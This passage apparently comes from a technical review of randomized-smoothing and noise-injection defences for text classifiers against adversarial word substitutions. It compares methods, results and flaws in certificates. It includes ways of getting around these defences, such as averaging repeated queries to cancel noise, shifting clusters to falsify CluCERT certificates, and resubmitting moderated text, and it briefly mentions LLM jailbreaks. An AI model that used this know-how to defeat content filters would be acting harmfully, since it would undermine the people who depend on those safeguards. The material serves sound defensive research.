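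Moon and colleagues timed RSMI with RoBERTa on QNLI, using one graphics processor. Training took 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and inference took 3.5 times as long as for an undefended model. Without masking, inference took no longer than for an undefended model. They report the same for SAFER, although it has to label many copies of each input, so the timings probably leave out most of the voting or depend on the processor running the copies in parallel.

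The theorem in the paper should not be used to compute a certificate. For several noise layers it gives the radius

(1 / 2σ₁) × ∏(1 + σ_l²) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

where p_a and p_b are the average scores of the top two labels and the product runs over the layers after the first. With σ₁ in the denominator, less noise would give a larger guarantee. For one noise layer with σ = 0.4, two labels and a top score of 0.9, this formula gives 3.2, whereas the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.51. The mistake comes from a lemma that uses σ where it should use 1/σ. The factors (1 + σ²) are doubtful as well, because the proof treats each later layer as a bell-shaped function, which real layers are not. Moon and colleagues themselves rest their case on the experiments, since nothing guarantees that an attacked text stays within the radius.

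### Text-RS: a synonym swap as a small shift

Training against the worst possible substitution normally requires searching a huge number of word combinations. In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) observed that the vectors of synonyms are close together, at distances that cluster around an average. Their method, Text-RS, therefore treats a substitution as a small shift in the word's vector, and randomly shifts all the word vectors at once during training.

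Each word has its own noise level, which starts at the largest distance among the word's five nearest synonyms. Training can shrink it by a factor that the model learns along with its weights. The training loss rewards correct labels and similar outputs with and without noise, and a third term pulls synonyms' vectors together and pushes other words away. Text-RS thus avoids the search over combinations but still needs a list of neighbours for each word. At test time it labels 20 noisy copies and returns the most common label, or abstains if the lead could be due to chance.

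The accompanying theorem shows how the required noise grows. With two labels, if the attacker may replace d words, word i needs a noise level of at least

σ_i ≥ √d × δ_i / Φ⁻¹(p)

where δ_i is the distance from the word to its farthest allowed synonym. At a vote share of 0.9, this is 0.78δ_i for one word and 1.56δ_i for four. If the noise never exceeds δ_i, as the design intends, the number of words covered is at most Φ⁻¹(p)². Twenty unanimous votes establish only that p is above 0.86 at 95% confidence, and this is enough for one word. Anyone who wanted a larger certificate would need many more copies. Zhang and colleagues report no certified accuracy, only accuracy under attack.

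On IMDB, a CNN with Text-RS kept 81.8% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 77.4% for interval bounds, 75.4% for RanMASK and 5.3% without a defence. The advantage was smaller with BERT, where Text-RS kept 38.3% under BERT-Attack, compared with 37.1% for the best other defence and 10.5% without one. These tests used only 500 texts, so a gap of about one point could easily be due to chance.

One ablation separates noise at test time from noise in training, so it comes close to the test that the work on SAFER and RanMASK lacked.

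| CNN on IMDB | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 88.8% | 5.3% |
| Noise at test time only | 78.4% | 66.8% |
| Noise in training too, at fixed levels | 85.1% | 67.2% |
| Learned noise levels | 85.6% | 76.9% |
| Full Text-RS | 86.7% | 81.8% |

Adding noise during training mostly restored clean accuracy and barely changed the result under attack. The further gains came from adjusting the noise to each word and moving synonyms closer together. If the attacker could see only the votes, some of the jump from 5.3% to 66.8% may come from hiding useful scores, which is a known effect.

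The measurements provide little support for the claim that Text-RS trains efficiently. The only timing reported is an average of 3.35 hours over all the models in the study, with no breakdown by method. Zhang and colleagues also warn that generating noise for every word makes the method impractical for long texts.

### DiffuseDef: removing noise before classification

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Rei and Specia, 2024) is based on diffusion models, which generate images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the text into a hidden state, and a small final part, which turns the hidden state into a label. DiffuseDef inserts a single layer between them that removes noise from the hidden state.

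Training has two stages. The encoder and final part first learn the task, usually by an existing method such as FreeLB++, which shifts word vectors in directions that raise the loss. The defender then freezes these weights and trains only the new layer. For each text, training picks a random step t, up to 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, and mixes noise into the hidden state h:

h_t = √ᾱ_t × h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

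Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t starts close to 1 and falls as t grows, so later steps contain more noise. The layer learns to predict ε from h_t and t. This stage uses neither attacked texts nor labels.

At test time the encoder runs once per input. The defender makes ten copies of the encoder's output, adds a little noise to each, and passes each through the new layer five times. Every pass subtracts the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The final part of the model then labels the input using the average of the ten hidden states.

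In one example, an attack replaced "Manchester United" with "Manchester Nations" in a football story, which changed the predicted label from Sports to World. After three denoising steps, the label was Sports again. After five, BERT's word-prediction layer decoded the altered word as "united".

The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT on 1,000 texts, averaged over five random seeds. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.

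| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| RSMI | 52.6% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 54.4% | 51.1% |
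| RSMI and DiffuseDef | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than one point, while accuracy under attack rose by 21 to 43 points. These gains do not depend on voting, because the final part returns ordinary scores. Both the denoising and the averaging matter. On AG News, removing the averaging lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 84.5% to 64.2%, and removing the denoising lowered it to 57.1%.

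The reason the method works is less clear. Li and colleagues found that it brings the hidden states of clean and attacked texts closer together, but only by 11% to 15%. They also found fewer texts in which any single word had a high importance score, so part of the gain probably comes from misleading the attacker's search. Attackers who could read the model's weights and gradients did better, and two such attacks reduced accuracy on IMDB to 50.3% and 28.2%. Even these attacks were general-purpose, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found no published attack designed to work through the denoiser of a text defence.

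Li and colleagues measured how many billions of arithmetic operations inference takes per text. Ordinary BERT uses 46, DiffuseDef uses 267, and SAFER and RanMASK each use 459 with ten copies. With one denoising step instead of five, DiffuseDef uses only 96, and its accuracy under TextFooler stays about the same. The paper lists 92 for RSMI, which covers only two forward passes and so leaves out the passes needed for its votes.

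Training DiffuseDef's new layer took six hours on AG News and four on IMDB, about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training of the classifier. This appears to exclude the first stage, which takes 10.5 times as long as ordinary training when it uses FreeLB++. A defender could skip FreeLB++, because DiffuseDef on an ordinary BERT still kept 80.3% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

### What each method trains and where it averages

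| | RSMI | Text-RS | DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | The whole classifier | The whole classifier and the noise levels | One added layer |
| Place of the noise | Outputs of several layers | Word vectors | Encoder output |
| What the defender combines | Labels or scores | Labels | Hidden states |
| Encoder runs per input | 6 or 56, plus a backward pass | 20 | 1 |

DiffuseDef saves computation by averaging after the encoder, but all ten copies then start from the same hidden state. If an attack has shifted that state a long way, every copy starts with the same shift. RSMI can mask the attacker's word before the encoder processes it, so some of its copies may be unaffected by the change.

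## Averaging without retraining the classifier

RSMI, Text-RS and DiffuseDef all need access to the model's internals. A defender who rents a classifier can still run it on altered copies of the input and take a vote over the labels. But unless the classifier was trained on altered text, the vote is useful only if it can already classify most of the copies correctly. The defender can help by making smaller changes to the text or by repairing each copy before classifying it (denoising).

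### How much damage an unmodified classifier tolerates

Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard as a meme filter. This ready-made model labels an image and its text "Safe" or "Unsafe" under a written policy. They replaced words at random, either anywhere in the text or only in a suffix added after the original text. The table gives the accuracy with no noise on the image.

| Chance of replacing each word | Anywhere in the text | Only in the suffix |
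|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 32.4% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 88.8% |

Accuracy in the first row is 100% because Delattre and colleagues kept only memes that LLaVA-Guard had already labelled "Unsafe". "Unsafe" is therefore always the correct answer, but the policy tells the model to answer "Safe" if the intent is ambiguous. A caption in which half of the words are random probably counts as ambiguous, which would explain why accuracy falls far below 50%. A classifier that sorts news by topic might lose much less accuracy.

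Restricting the noise to the suffix preserves the original message, but the certificate then covers only attacks that append words. That may suit a system in which an attacker can only add to a trusted text, but it gives no guarantee for a product review written entirely by the attacker.

### Voting over excerpts (Sample Shielding)

Deleting words does less harm than replacing them with random ones, because it adds nothing misleading. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, used this in a defence called Sample Shielding. The defender draws 100 random excerpts, each containing 30% of the text, labels each with the unmodified classifier, and returns the majority label. Most attack programs change as few words as possible, so many excerpts contain only a few of the changed words.

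The excerpts can consist of single words or whole sentences. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was slightly higher with sentences (78.1%) than with words (74.4%). On AG News, it was only 29.6% with sentences, compared with 75.5% with words, because a short news item has too few sentences to sample from.

Rusert and Srinivasan argue that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries. Their attacker therefore works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text. They tested one attacker who does not know about the defence and another who also runs the defence on the private copy. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with excerpts made of words.

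| What the attacker searched against | Who labels the finished text | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | Plain BERT | 18.7% | 1.0% |
| Plain BERT | BERT with 100 excerpts | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| BERT with 30 excerpts | The same vote that ended the search | 48% | 18% |
| BERT with 30 excerpts | A vote over 30 new excerpts | 81% | 80% |

The last two rows come from tests on only 100 texts per dataset, but the gap between them is too large to be chance. Many of the attacker's successes occur because a vote happens to be wrong and the search stops early. A new vote over different excerpts usually returns the right label. Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the final vote 100 times on the attacked IMDB reviews, and accuracy never fell below 75%.

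The 80% is still optimistic, because an attacker who repeated each vote a few times before stopping would discard the accidental successes and keep searching. RanMASK should benefit in the same way, since it also draws new random copies for each answer. Sample Shielding and RanMASK are roughly level on AG News when the attack queries the defended model directly. Sample Shielding scores 48% under TextFooler and 38% under BERT-Attack, while Rusert and Srinivasan quote 38% and 49% for RanMASK, measured on different test texts.

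Sample Shielding has no certificate, but RanMASK's argument would provide one for replaced words. One replaced word appears in 30% of the excerpts, so a vote share above 0.80 would be enough to certify the prediction. With two replaced words, about 51% of the excerpts contain at least one of them, so no vote share would be high enough.

The method depends on texts that repeat their message. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8% on AG News, but from 92.4% to 76.8% on the short sentences of SST-2. On MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

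### Filling the gaps with the same model (SelfDenoise)

A large language model can often guess a missing word, so it can repair a masked copy of a text before classifying it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfDenoise, which uses one model for both jobs. The method adapts a 2020 defence for images that places a separately trained noise-removing network in front of the classifier. The defender masks random words as in RanMASK, asks the model to fill the blanks and then classify the result, and takes a vote over many copies.

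The instructions include worked examples. One shows "___ reassembled from ___ cutting-room ___ of any ___ daytime ___", followed by the completed sentence "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap". These examples take the place of training, and the model's weights do not change.

RanMASK's certificate still applies because the model that fills the blanks receives only the masked copy, so it cannot pass on information about the hidden words. The filling step and the classifier together form a new base classifier.

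#### When to fill the blanks and when to drop them

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for choosing between filling the blanks and deleting them. In the paper's experiments, the model fills the blanks at masking rates up to 60%, and the defender deletes them at rates of 70% or more.

For example, if the headline "Season grades for every college football team this fall" is missing only "college" and "this", the model can restore something very close to the original. If only "grades" is left, the model may write a fluent sentence about school exams, and the classifier then sees eight invented words that point to the wrong topic. Deleting the blanks instead leaves only "grades", which is weak evidence but comes from the text. The copies then resemble those of CERT-ED, except that the classifier has not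 trained on them.

Filling in the blanks takes two model calls per copy, one to write out the completed text and one to classify it, while deleting them takes only the classification call. Ji and colleagues used 500 copies to certify a text, which requires 1,000 calls with filling and 500 with deletion. The difference in forward passes is larger, because a language model needs a separate pass for each word or piece of a word it writes. Writing out a 40-word news item takes at least 40 passes, whereas a one-word label takes only a few.

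#### Certified accuracy

Both papers used Alpaca, an instruction-following model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA in 2023. For attacks on 5% of a text's words, or two words in a 40-word news item, they report that SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative gains, like the percentages they give for the attack tests. The certified accuracies come from 100 texts per dataset.

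Filling the blanks seems to have contributed nothing to these gains. For each attack size, Ji and colleagues chose the masking rate that worked best on separate validation texts. For SelfDenoise, this rate was always at most 50% or at least 70%. At 50% or less, RanMASK's formula cannot certify even one changed word, and at 70% or more, SelfDenoise deletes the blanks instead of filling them. Every certificate that covers at least one changed word therefore comes from deletion, which takes one model call per copy. The gain over RanMASK suggests that Alpaca classifies shortened texts more accurately than texts full of blank markers.

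The comparison also leaves out RanMASK's training on masked text, since neither method changed Alpaca's weights. It shows that denoising improves on masking alone, but not that denoising can match a classifier trained on masked text.

#### Accuracy under attack

In the attack tests, Ji and colleagues masked only 5% of the words, so the model did fill in the blanks. The attacker could change up to 10% of the words. The table gives results for 200 texts per dataset.

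| Defence for Alpaca | SST-2, clean | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

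Without perturbed training, RanMASK barely improves on the undefended model. SelfDenoise adds 12 to 13 points on AG News, but on SST-2 it beats SAFER under TextBugger by just three texts.

Filling about two blanks in a news item helps a surprising amount, possibly because Alpaca also corrects misspellings elsewhere in the text while writing it out. DeepWordBug and TextBugger both rely on misspellings, so this would undo part of the attack. Testing against an attack that uses only correctly spelled words would help show whether this explanation is right.

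### Rewriting the text once

If much of the benefit comes from rewriting, a defender might rewrite the received text once and skip the vote. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate language model, T5, to do this and left the classifier unchanged. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and taught T5 to turn each attacked version, including those from partway through an attack, back into the original, and to leave ordinary texts alone.

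On AG News, 73.0% of TextFooler's attacks failed against this defence, compared with 52.6% for Sample Shielding and 18.2% for undefended BERT. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On SST-2, the share of failed attacks rose from 4.8% to only 24.0%. The same rewriter also raised the share from 5.0% to 25.1% for a RoBERTa classifier it had not been trained for.

Rewriting the input before classifying it takes one call to the rewriter and one to the classifier, far fewer than a vote among hundreds of copies requires. But the defender has to train the rewriter on examples of attacks, and cannot compute a certificate without the vote share from random copies.

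### Synonyms and clustering (CluCERT)

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues posted in December 2025, keeps the vote but avoids asking a large language model to repair every copy. They object that SelfDenoise is slow and never checks whether the words it fills in preserve the meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rates the importance of each word, and the defender removes the least informative ones.
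2. The defender makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words with similar ones from WordNet, nearby word vectors and specialist word lists.
3. A small BERT model turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning. The defender groups similar copies and discards all but the largest group, or cluster.
4. The large language model classifies the remaining copies, and the defender takes a vote.

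In an example from Wang and colleagues' AAAI 2026 version, the first step shortens the sentence about the airline to "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers". In one of the copies, "travel" then replaces "flights" and "care" replaces "concern".

The table gives the average number of certified word changes with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, and the success rate of TextBugger attacks against Vicuna, an open model. For the certificates, RanMASK and SelfDenoise also received the shortened texts.

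| Method | Certified words, SST-2 | Certified words, AG News | Successful attacks, SST-2 | Successful attacks, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 44.6% | 34.4% |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | not reported | not reported |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 41.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the gain over SelfDenoise comes from using synonyms, and clustering adds only 0.07 certified words on SST-2 and 0.13 on AG News. Shortening the text seems to matter more against attacks. Without shortening, TextBugger succeeded against 45.5% of the SST-2 texts, slightly more than against SelfDenoise.

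Wang and colleagues estimate that CluCERT processes 1,000 copies of a text about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise. CluCERT looks up synonyms without calling a model, so each copy needs at most one call to the large language model, plus a pass through the small BERT model for clustering. SelfDenoise makes an extra call for each copy, and the speed-up is more than twofold because that call writes out a whole text.

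### Whether discarding copies keeps the certificate valid

Wang and colleagues argue that copies with the right meaning gather in one large cluster, while copies that have drifted scatter among smaller ones. They support this with two results. In the first, they assume that clustering raises the right label's vote share and lowers every other label's by at least a fixed amount, and conclude that the certificate then covers more words. Because the number of words is rounded down, the proof shows only that it cannot cover fewer. The second result shows that if copies with similar vectors usually get the same label, the votes in a tight cluster are nearly unanimous, though possibly for the wrong label.

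Both results apply to the text the defender received. A certificate must also cover every text an attacker could have written instead, and neither result bounds how far an attack can move the vote after clustering. The constructed example below has two labels, and an attack can affect 200 of 1,000 copies, so Δ is 0.2.

| | Cluster A, right label | Cluster A, wrong label | Cluster B, right label | Cluster B, wrong label |
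|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 540 | 60 | 60 | 340 |
| After the attack | 340 | 60 | 60 | 540 |

Without clustering, the right label leads by 600 votes to 400. This gap of 0.2 is less than the required 0.4, so the text gets no certificate. With clustering, the defender keeps only cluster A, where the right label leads by 0.9 to 0.1. This gap of 0.8 is large enough, so the text gets a certificate. But if an attacker moves 200 copies from A to B, B becomes the larger cluster and the defender keeps it instead. The wrong label then wins with 90% of the vote, so the certificate was false.

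A defender can discard copies safely as long as the filter judges each copy on its own and the discarded copies still count towards the total. If the filter in the example worked this way, the right label would have 540 of 1,000 votes and the wrong label 60. That gap of 0.48 would be large enough for a certificate, and even after the attack the right label would lead by at least 340 to 260. CluCERT's filter compares the copies with one another, so the attacker can influence which ones it keeps.

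The synonyms cause a separate problem because the proof assumes that the copies of the original and attacked texts are identical once the defender has replaced all the changed words. This is true for SelfDenoise, which fills a blank without seeing the hidden word. But if the attacker has replaced "thoughtful" with "polite", CluCERT apparently draws from the synonyms of "polite", and the copies differ. CluCERT's bound leaves out this difference, which SAFER's overlap measure accounts for. The bound also contains a factor γ, which Wang and colleagues set to roughly p under the same independence assumption that weakens RanMASK's β.

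Even a valid certificate of this form would cover only changes to the shortened text. The attacker edits the full text, and changing one word may alter the language model's ratings of the others. A single edit could then change several words in the shortened text, so a certificate covering three word changes there does not guarantee that the label would stay the same after three changes to the full text.

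## Adding noise to hidden layers at inference only (AdvFooler)

SelfDenoise and CluCERT don't change the classifier's weights, but they run it on hundreds of copies of each text. AdvFooler, which Hoang and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2024, runs it once. It adds random noise to the hidden layers during that run and returns the resulting scores. It doesn't use a vote to cancel the noise, because the noise is meant to give a query-based attacker unreliable scores. Rusert and Srinivasan had already noticed that random excerpts make scores unreliable for attackers, but in Sample Shielding this was a by-product of the vote.

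The model turns the text into word vectors as usual. At each layer, the defender draws fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance ν for every number in the hidden state, adds it, and passes the result on. Two runs on the same text therefore give slightly different scores. RSMI has similar noise layers, but Moon and colleagues also train the model with the noise and combine several runs.

AdvFooler needs no training texts or synonym table, but the defender must control the software that runs the model. A customer who rents a classifier through a web service therefore cannot add AdvFooler.

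### How the noise changes an importance score

Split the classifier into two parts at the layer that receives the noise. The part h turns the text x into a hidden state h(x), and the part g_y turns the hidden state into the raw score (logit) for the true label y. If the noise v is small, the score changes almost in proportion to it:

g_y(h(x) + v) ≈ g_y(h(x)) + ∇g_y(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g_y lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the hidden state. The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and variance ν‖∇g_y(h(x))‖², where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

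A word's importance score compares two queries, the full text x and the text without the word, x⁻. Each query has its own noise, so the two variances add up. The noisy importance score has the true importance score as its mean, and its variance is

ν(‖∇g_y(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g_y(h(x⁻))‖²)

The paper's theorem leaves out the squares on the gradient lengths, although its derivation leads to them. For example, a gradient with components 2, 2 and 1 has length 3. Noise of variance ν in each component adds 4ν + 4ν + ν = 9ν to the score's variance, whereas the printed formula would give 3ν. The theorem covers noise at only one layer. With independent noise at every layer, the same approximation gives a total variance equal to the sum of the layers' contributions.

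For example, the noise can change the ranking of two candidate words in a headline. Suppose ν is 0.01 and every gradient has length 3, so each returned score has a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Query | True score for Sports | Noise | Returned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full headline | 5.0 | +0.1 | 5.1 |
| Without "football" | 4.2 | +0.3 | 4.5 |
| Without "grades" | 4.6 | −0.2 | 4.4 |

The true importance scores are 0.8 for "football" and 0.4 for "grades", but the attacker observes 0.6 and 0.7 and so starts with the wrong word. If the attacker queries the full headline once and reuses the answer, the noise in that answer shifts both scores equally and cannot change their order. Only the noise in the other two queries can reverse the order, and the chance of that is about 17%.

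The noise is more likely to change which word ranks as most important in a longer text, because more words can overtake the top one. Suppose that "football" has an importance score of 0.8 in a 40-word news item and the other 39 words have a score of 0. With noise added, a given one of those words outranks "football" only 3% of the time, but at least one of them does so about 32% of the time. Hoang and colleagues give a real example from AG News, in which "Airlines" was the most important word in a sentence until AdvFooler's noise put "Yesterday" ahead of it.

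The attacker then chooses a replacement, also using noisy scores. Even if all 50 synonyms that TextFooler may try for a word were equally harmless, the lowest returned score would be about 0.7 below the true value in this example, so the attacker would keep a useless swap.

Query counts fit this account. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries with or without the defence, so any increase comes from the search for replacements. With the defence, TextFooler's average against BERT rose from 317 queries to 701 on AG News and from 439 to 2,759 on IMDB. Accuracy under attack rose from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB, about level with SAFER. However, the noise probably leaves much of the ranking intact, because BERT kept far higher accuracy when Jin and colleagues made TextFooler choose words at random. Their test did place different limits on the attacker.

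### Harmful edits remain harmful

Hoang and colleagues assume that small noise leaves the model's average output unchanged. If so, a text that fools the original model will usually fool AdvFooler too. The defence makes such texts harder to find but doesn't remove them, so an attacker who obtains the weights could use the original model to find them in private.

AdvFooler was tested against HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to pick the most damaging changes to a text. HotFlip chose its changes using the original BERT, and the defended model then labelled each altered text five times and returned the most common label. Accuracy was 48.3% on AG News and 77.3% on IMDB, compared with 37.7% and 59.3% for BERT without noise.

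The assumption is therefore only roughly right. On IMDB, the noise restored the correct label for more than half of the reviews that HotFlip had flipped. If it only added symmetric errors to the scores, a flipped review would get its correct label back less than half the time. The average output seems to shift towards the correct label, and Hoang and colleagues suggest the noise may turn the model into a smoothed classifier. But the five-run vote contributed to these figures, and AdvFooler normally runs only once.

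### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise confuses the attacker more but also causes more mistakes on ordinary texts. Hoang and colleagues recommend measuring clean accuracy on a small labelled set and choosing the largest noise level ν that lowers it by at most one percentage point. BERT's clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.7% on AG News and from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDB.

AdvFooler's ν was tuned on the test set, so the small loss of clean accuracy is partly a result of that tuning. With 7,600 test items in AG News, the bias is probably slight. A defender with only 500 labelled texts would find ν harder to tune, because one percentage point is then five texts, and a different draw of noise could change how many texts are classified correctly.

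As ν increases, accuracy under attack at first rises while clean accuracy hardly changes, but beyond a certain point both fall. The turning point was about the same for all three attacks in the experiment, and the defender can find it using clean texts alone.

Part of the decline comes from accidental wrong labels, which attack programs count as successes. Such labels can also mislead an attacker. One kind of attack ignores the model's scores and starts from a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label. It moves back towards the original until the label changes, then keeps the last text before the change. If noise produces a wrong label along the way, the attack moves too far back and ends with a text that the model usually labels correctly. Hoang and colleagues measured 58.3% accuracy for BERT under such an attack, 78.8% with AdvFooler at a noise scale of 0.7, and 85.7% at 1.1.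 These figures exclude accidental successes, but a service that runs the model once would sometimes return the wrong label for the same texts.

### Where to put the noise

BERT places a marker, called the classification token, before the first word, and its classifier predicts the label from the vector at that position. Hoang and colleagues compared adding noise to this token alone with adding it to all tokens, both before and after the attention step, in which each layer mixes information between positions. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

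| Place of the noise | BERT, AG News | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, AG News | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings (word vectors) | 45.5% | 27.8% | 48.5% | 29.8% |
| Before attention, all tokens | 49.0% | 28.7% | 39.3% | 28.7% |
| Before attention, classification token | 38.9% | 25.6% | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| After attention, all tokens | 48.6% | 30.2% | 53.3% | 36.4% |
| After attention, classification token | 50.1% | 49.1% | 50.2% | 64.7% |

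On IMDB, adding noise to the classification token after attention performed far better than the other placements with both models. With BERT, it also reduced clean accuracy the least, by 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for noise on the input embeddings. The choice of token alone cannot explain this advantage, since noise on the same token before attention gave BERT's worst result. On AG News, several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

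The main results for RoBERTa on AG News use noise on all tokens after attention, so no single placement was best in every case. A defender may have to run attacks to choose a placement, but can choose ν using only clean texts.

In tests on AG News, noise in an early layer, which passes through more of the network, protected the model better than noise in a late one. Noise in every layer was clearly best, but if ν was the same in each test, this also meant more noise in total, which may explain some of the advantage.

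The pattern seems to differ for image classifiers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links the protection to the noise's variance and the model's behaviour around each input. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) summarize that paper's recommendation as adding a little noise to the second-to-last layer.

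### Whether the scores remain useful

Returning the same scores for every text would defeat every attack that relies on scores, but it would also make the scores worthless to customers. Hoang and colleagues therefore measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time when its score is 0.90 has a gap of five percentage points at that score. With AdvFooler, the error fell from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News and rose from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB.

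On average, then, the scores are about as reliable as before. The score for any one text may still be unreliable, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

### Adding the noise to adversarially trained models

Because AdvFooler does not change the weights, a defender can add it to a model whose training already gives it some protection. Hoang and colleagues tested this on models trained with FreeLB and InfoBERT. FreeLB is the forerunner of FreeLB++, the training method used with DiffuseDef. InfoBERT uses measures from information theory to refine the features the model learns. The table gives accuracy under attack, with BERT as the underlying model.

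| Defence | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFooler alone | 50.1% | 50.1% | 53.4% | 42.4% | 49.1% | 40.7% |
| FreeLB | 47.3% | 49.9% | 52.0% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 21.8% |
| FreeLB and AdvFooler | 62.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| InfoBERT | 45.2% | 47.5% | 56.0% | 22.5% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
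| InfoBERT and AdvFooler | 64.3% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 46.6% | 51.7% | 42.1% |

Adding the noise lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.7 points in every case. On AG News, the combinations beat either part alone by roughly ten points or more. On IMDB, they did much better than the trained models but barely better than AdvFooler alone under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Against those two attacks, a defender who already uses AdvFooler on long reviews would gain little from the extra training.

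### No certificate and no fixed answer

AdvFooler has no certificate. One noisy run gives almost no information about the vote share, and even a precise vote share would certify only a radius in the hidden space. An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, which divides the noise variance by the number of repeats.

A text near the boundary between two labels can get a different label from one run to the next. Suppose the noise gives the gap between the top two raw scores a standard deviation of 0.42. If the gap without noise is 2, the label almost never changes, but if it is 0.3, the runner-up wins in about 24% of runs. If a moderation filter rejected a comment this close to the boundary, the user could resubmit it unchanged and would need about four attempts, on average, to get it through. The one-point limit on lost accuracy does not prevent this, because accuracy is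 averaged over all texts and most of them are far from the boundary.

### Later defences that add noise only at inference

Random Logit Scaling, from July 2026, keeps labels stable by randomizing only the scores. The defender runs the model normally, then multiplies all its raw scores by one random positive number, for instance between 0.5 and 10. The highest score stays highest, so the label and the clean accuracy don't change. If two labels have raw scores of 2 and 1, the winning label's reported probability is 0.62 with a factor of 0.5 and almost 1 with a factor of 10.

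Dashtbani and colleagues tested the method only on images. On CIFAR-10, a strong score-based attack called Square succeeded against 59.9% of images when the factors went up to 10, compared with 70.9% with hidden-layer noise and 100% without a defence. The method made the model's confidence scores less reliable, raising expected calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0%, whereas hidden-layer noise left it unchanged. It also gives little protection against attacks that use only the label, but AdvFooler's noise can disrupt these attacks.

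It would have a further weakness if applied to text. It multiplies every raw score by the same factor, so the ratio between two gaps stays the same. If Sports, World and Business have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the gap between Sports and World is always half the gap between Sports and Business. An attacker who sees the scaled scores could track this ratio without repeating any query. With only two labels there is no such ratio, so the method might suit sentiment classification better than news topic classification.

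*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also alters the scores, but without making a new random choice for each query. It makes the reported loss either too high or too low, depending on the input. If the choice were random for each query, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. With a 90% chance of one value, this would take about ten queries on average. More extreme probabilities would increase the number of queries needed but would not prevent the attack.

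Work on large language models has mostly used noise to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the prompt's embedding vectors and combines the model's outputs over several noisy copies. This is ensemble inference, so it takes more computation than a single run. The paper compares ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that changes only each vector's length, since the direction may carry much of the meaning. It also tests noise at right angles to the vector.

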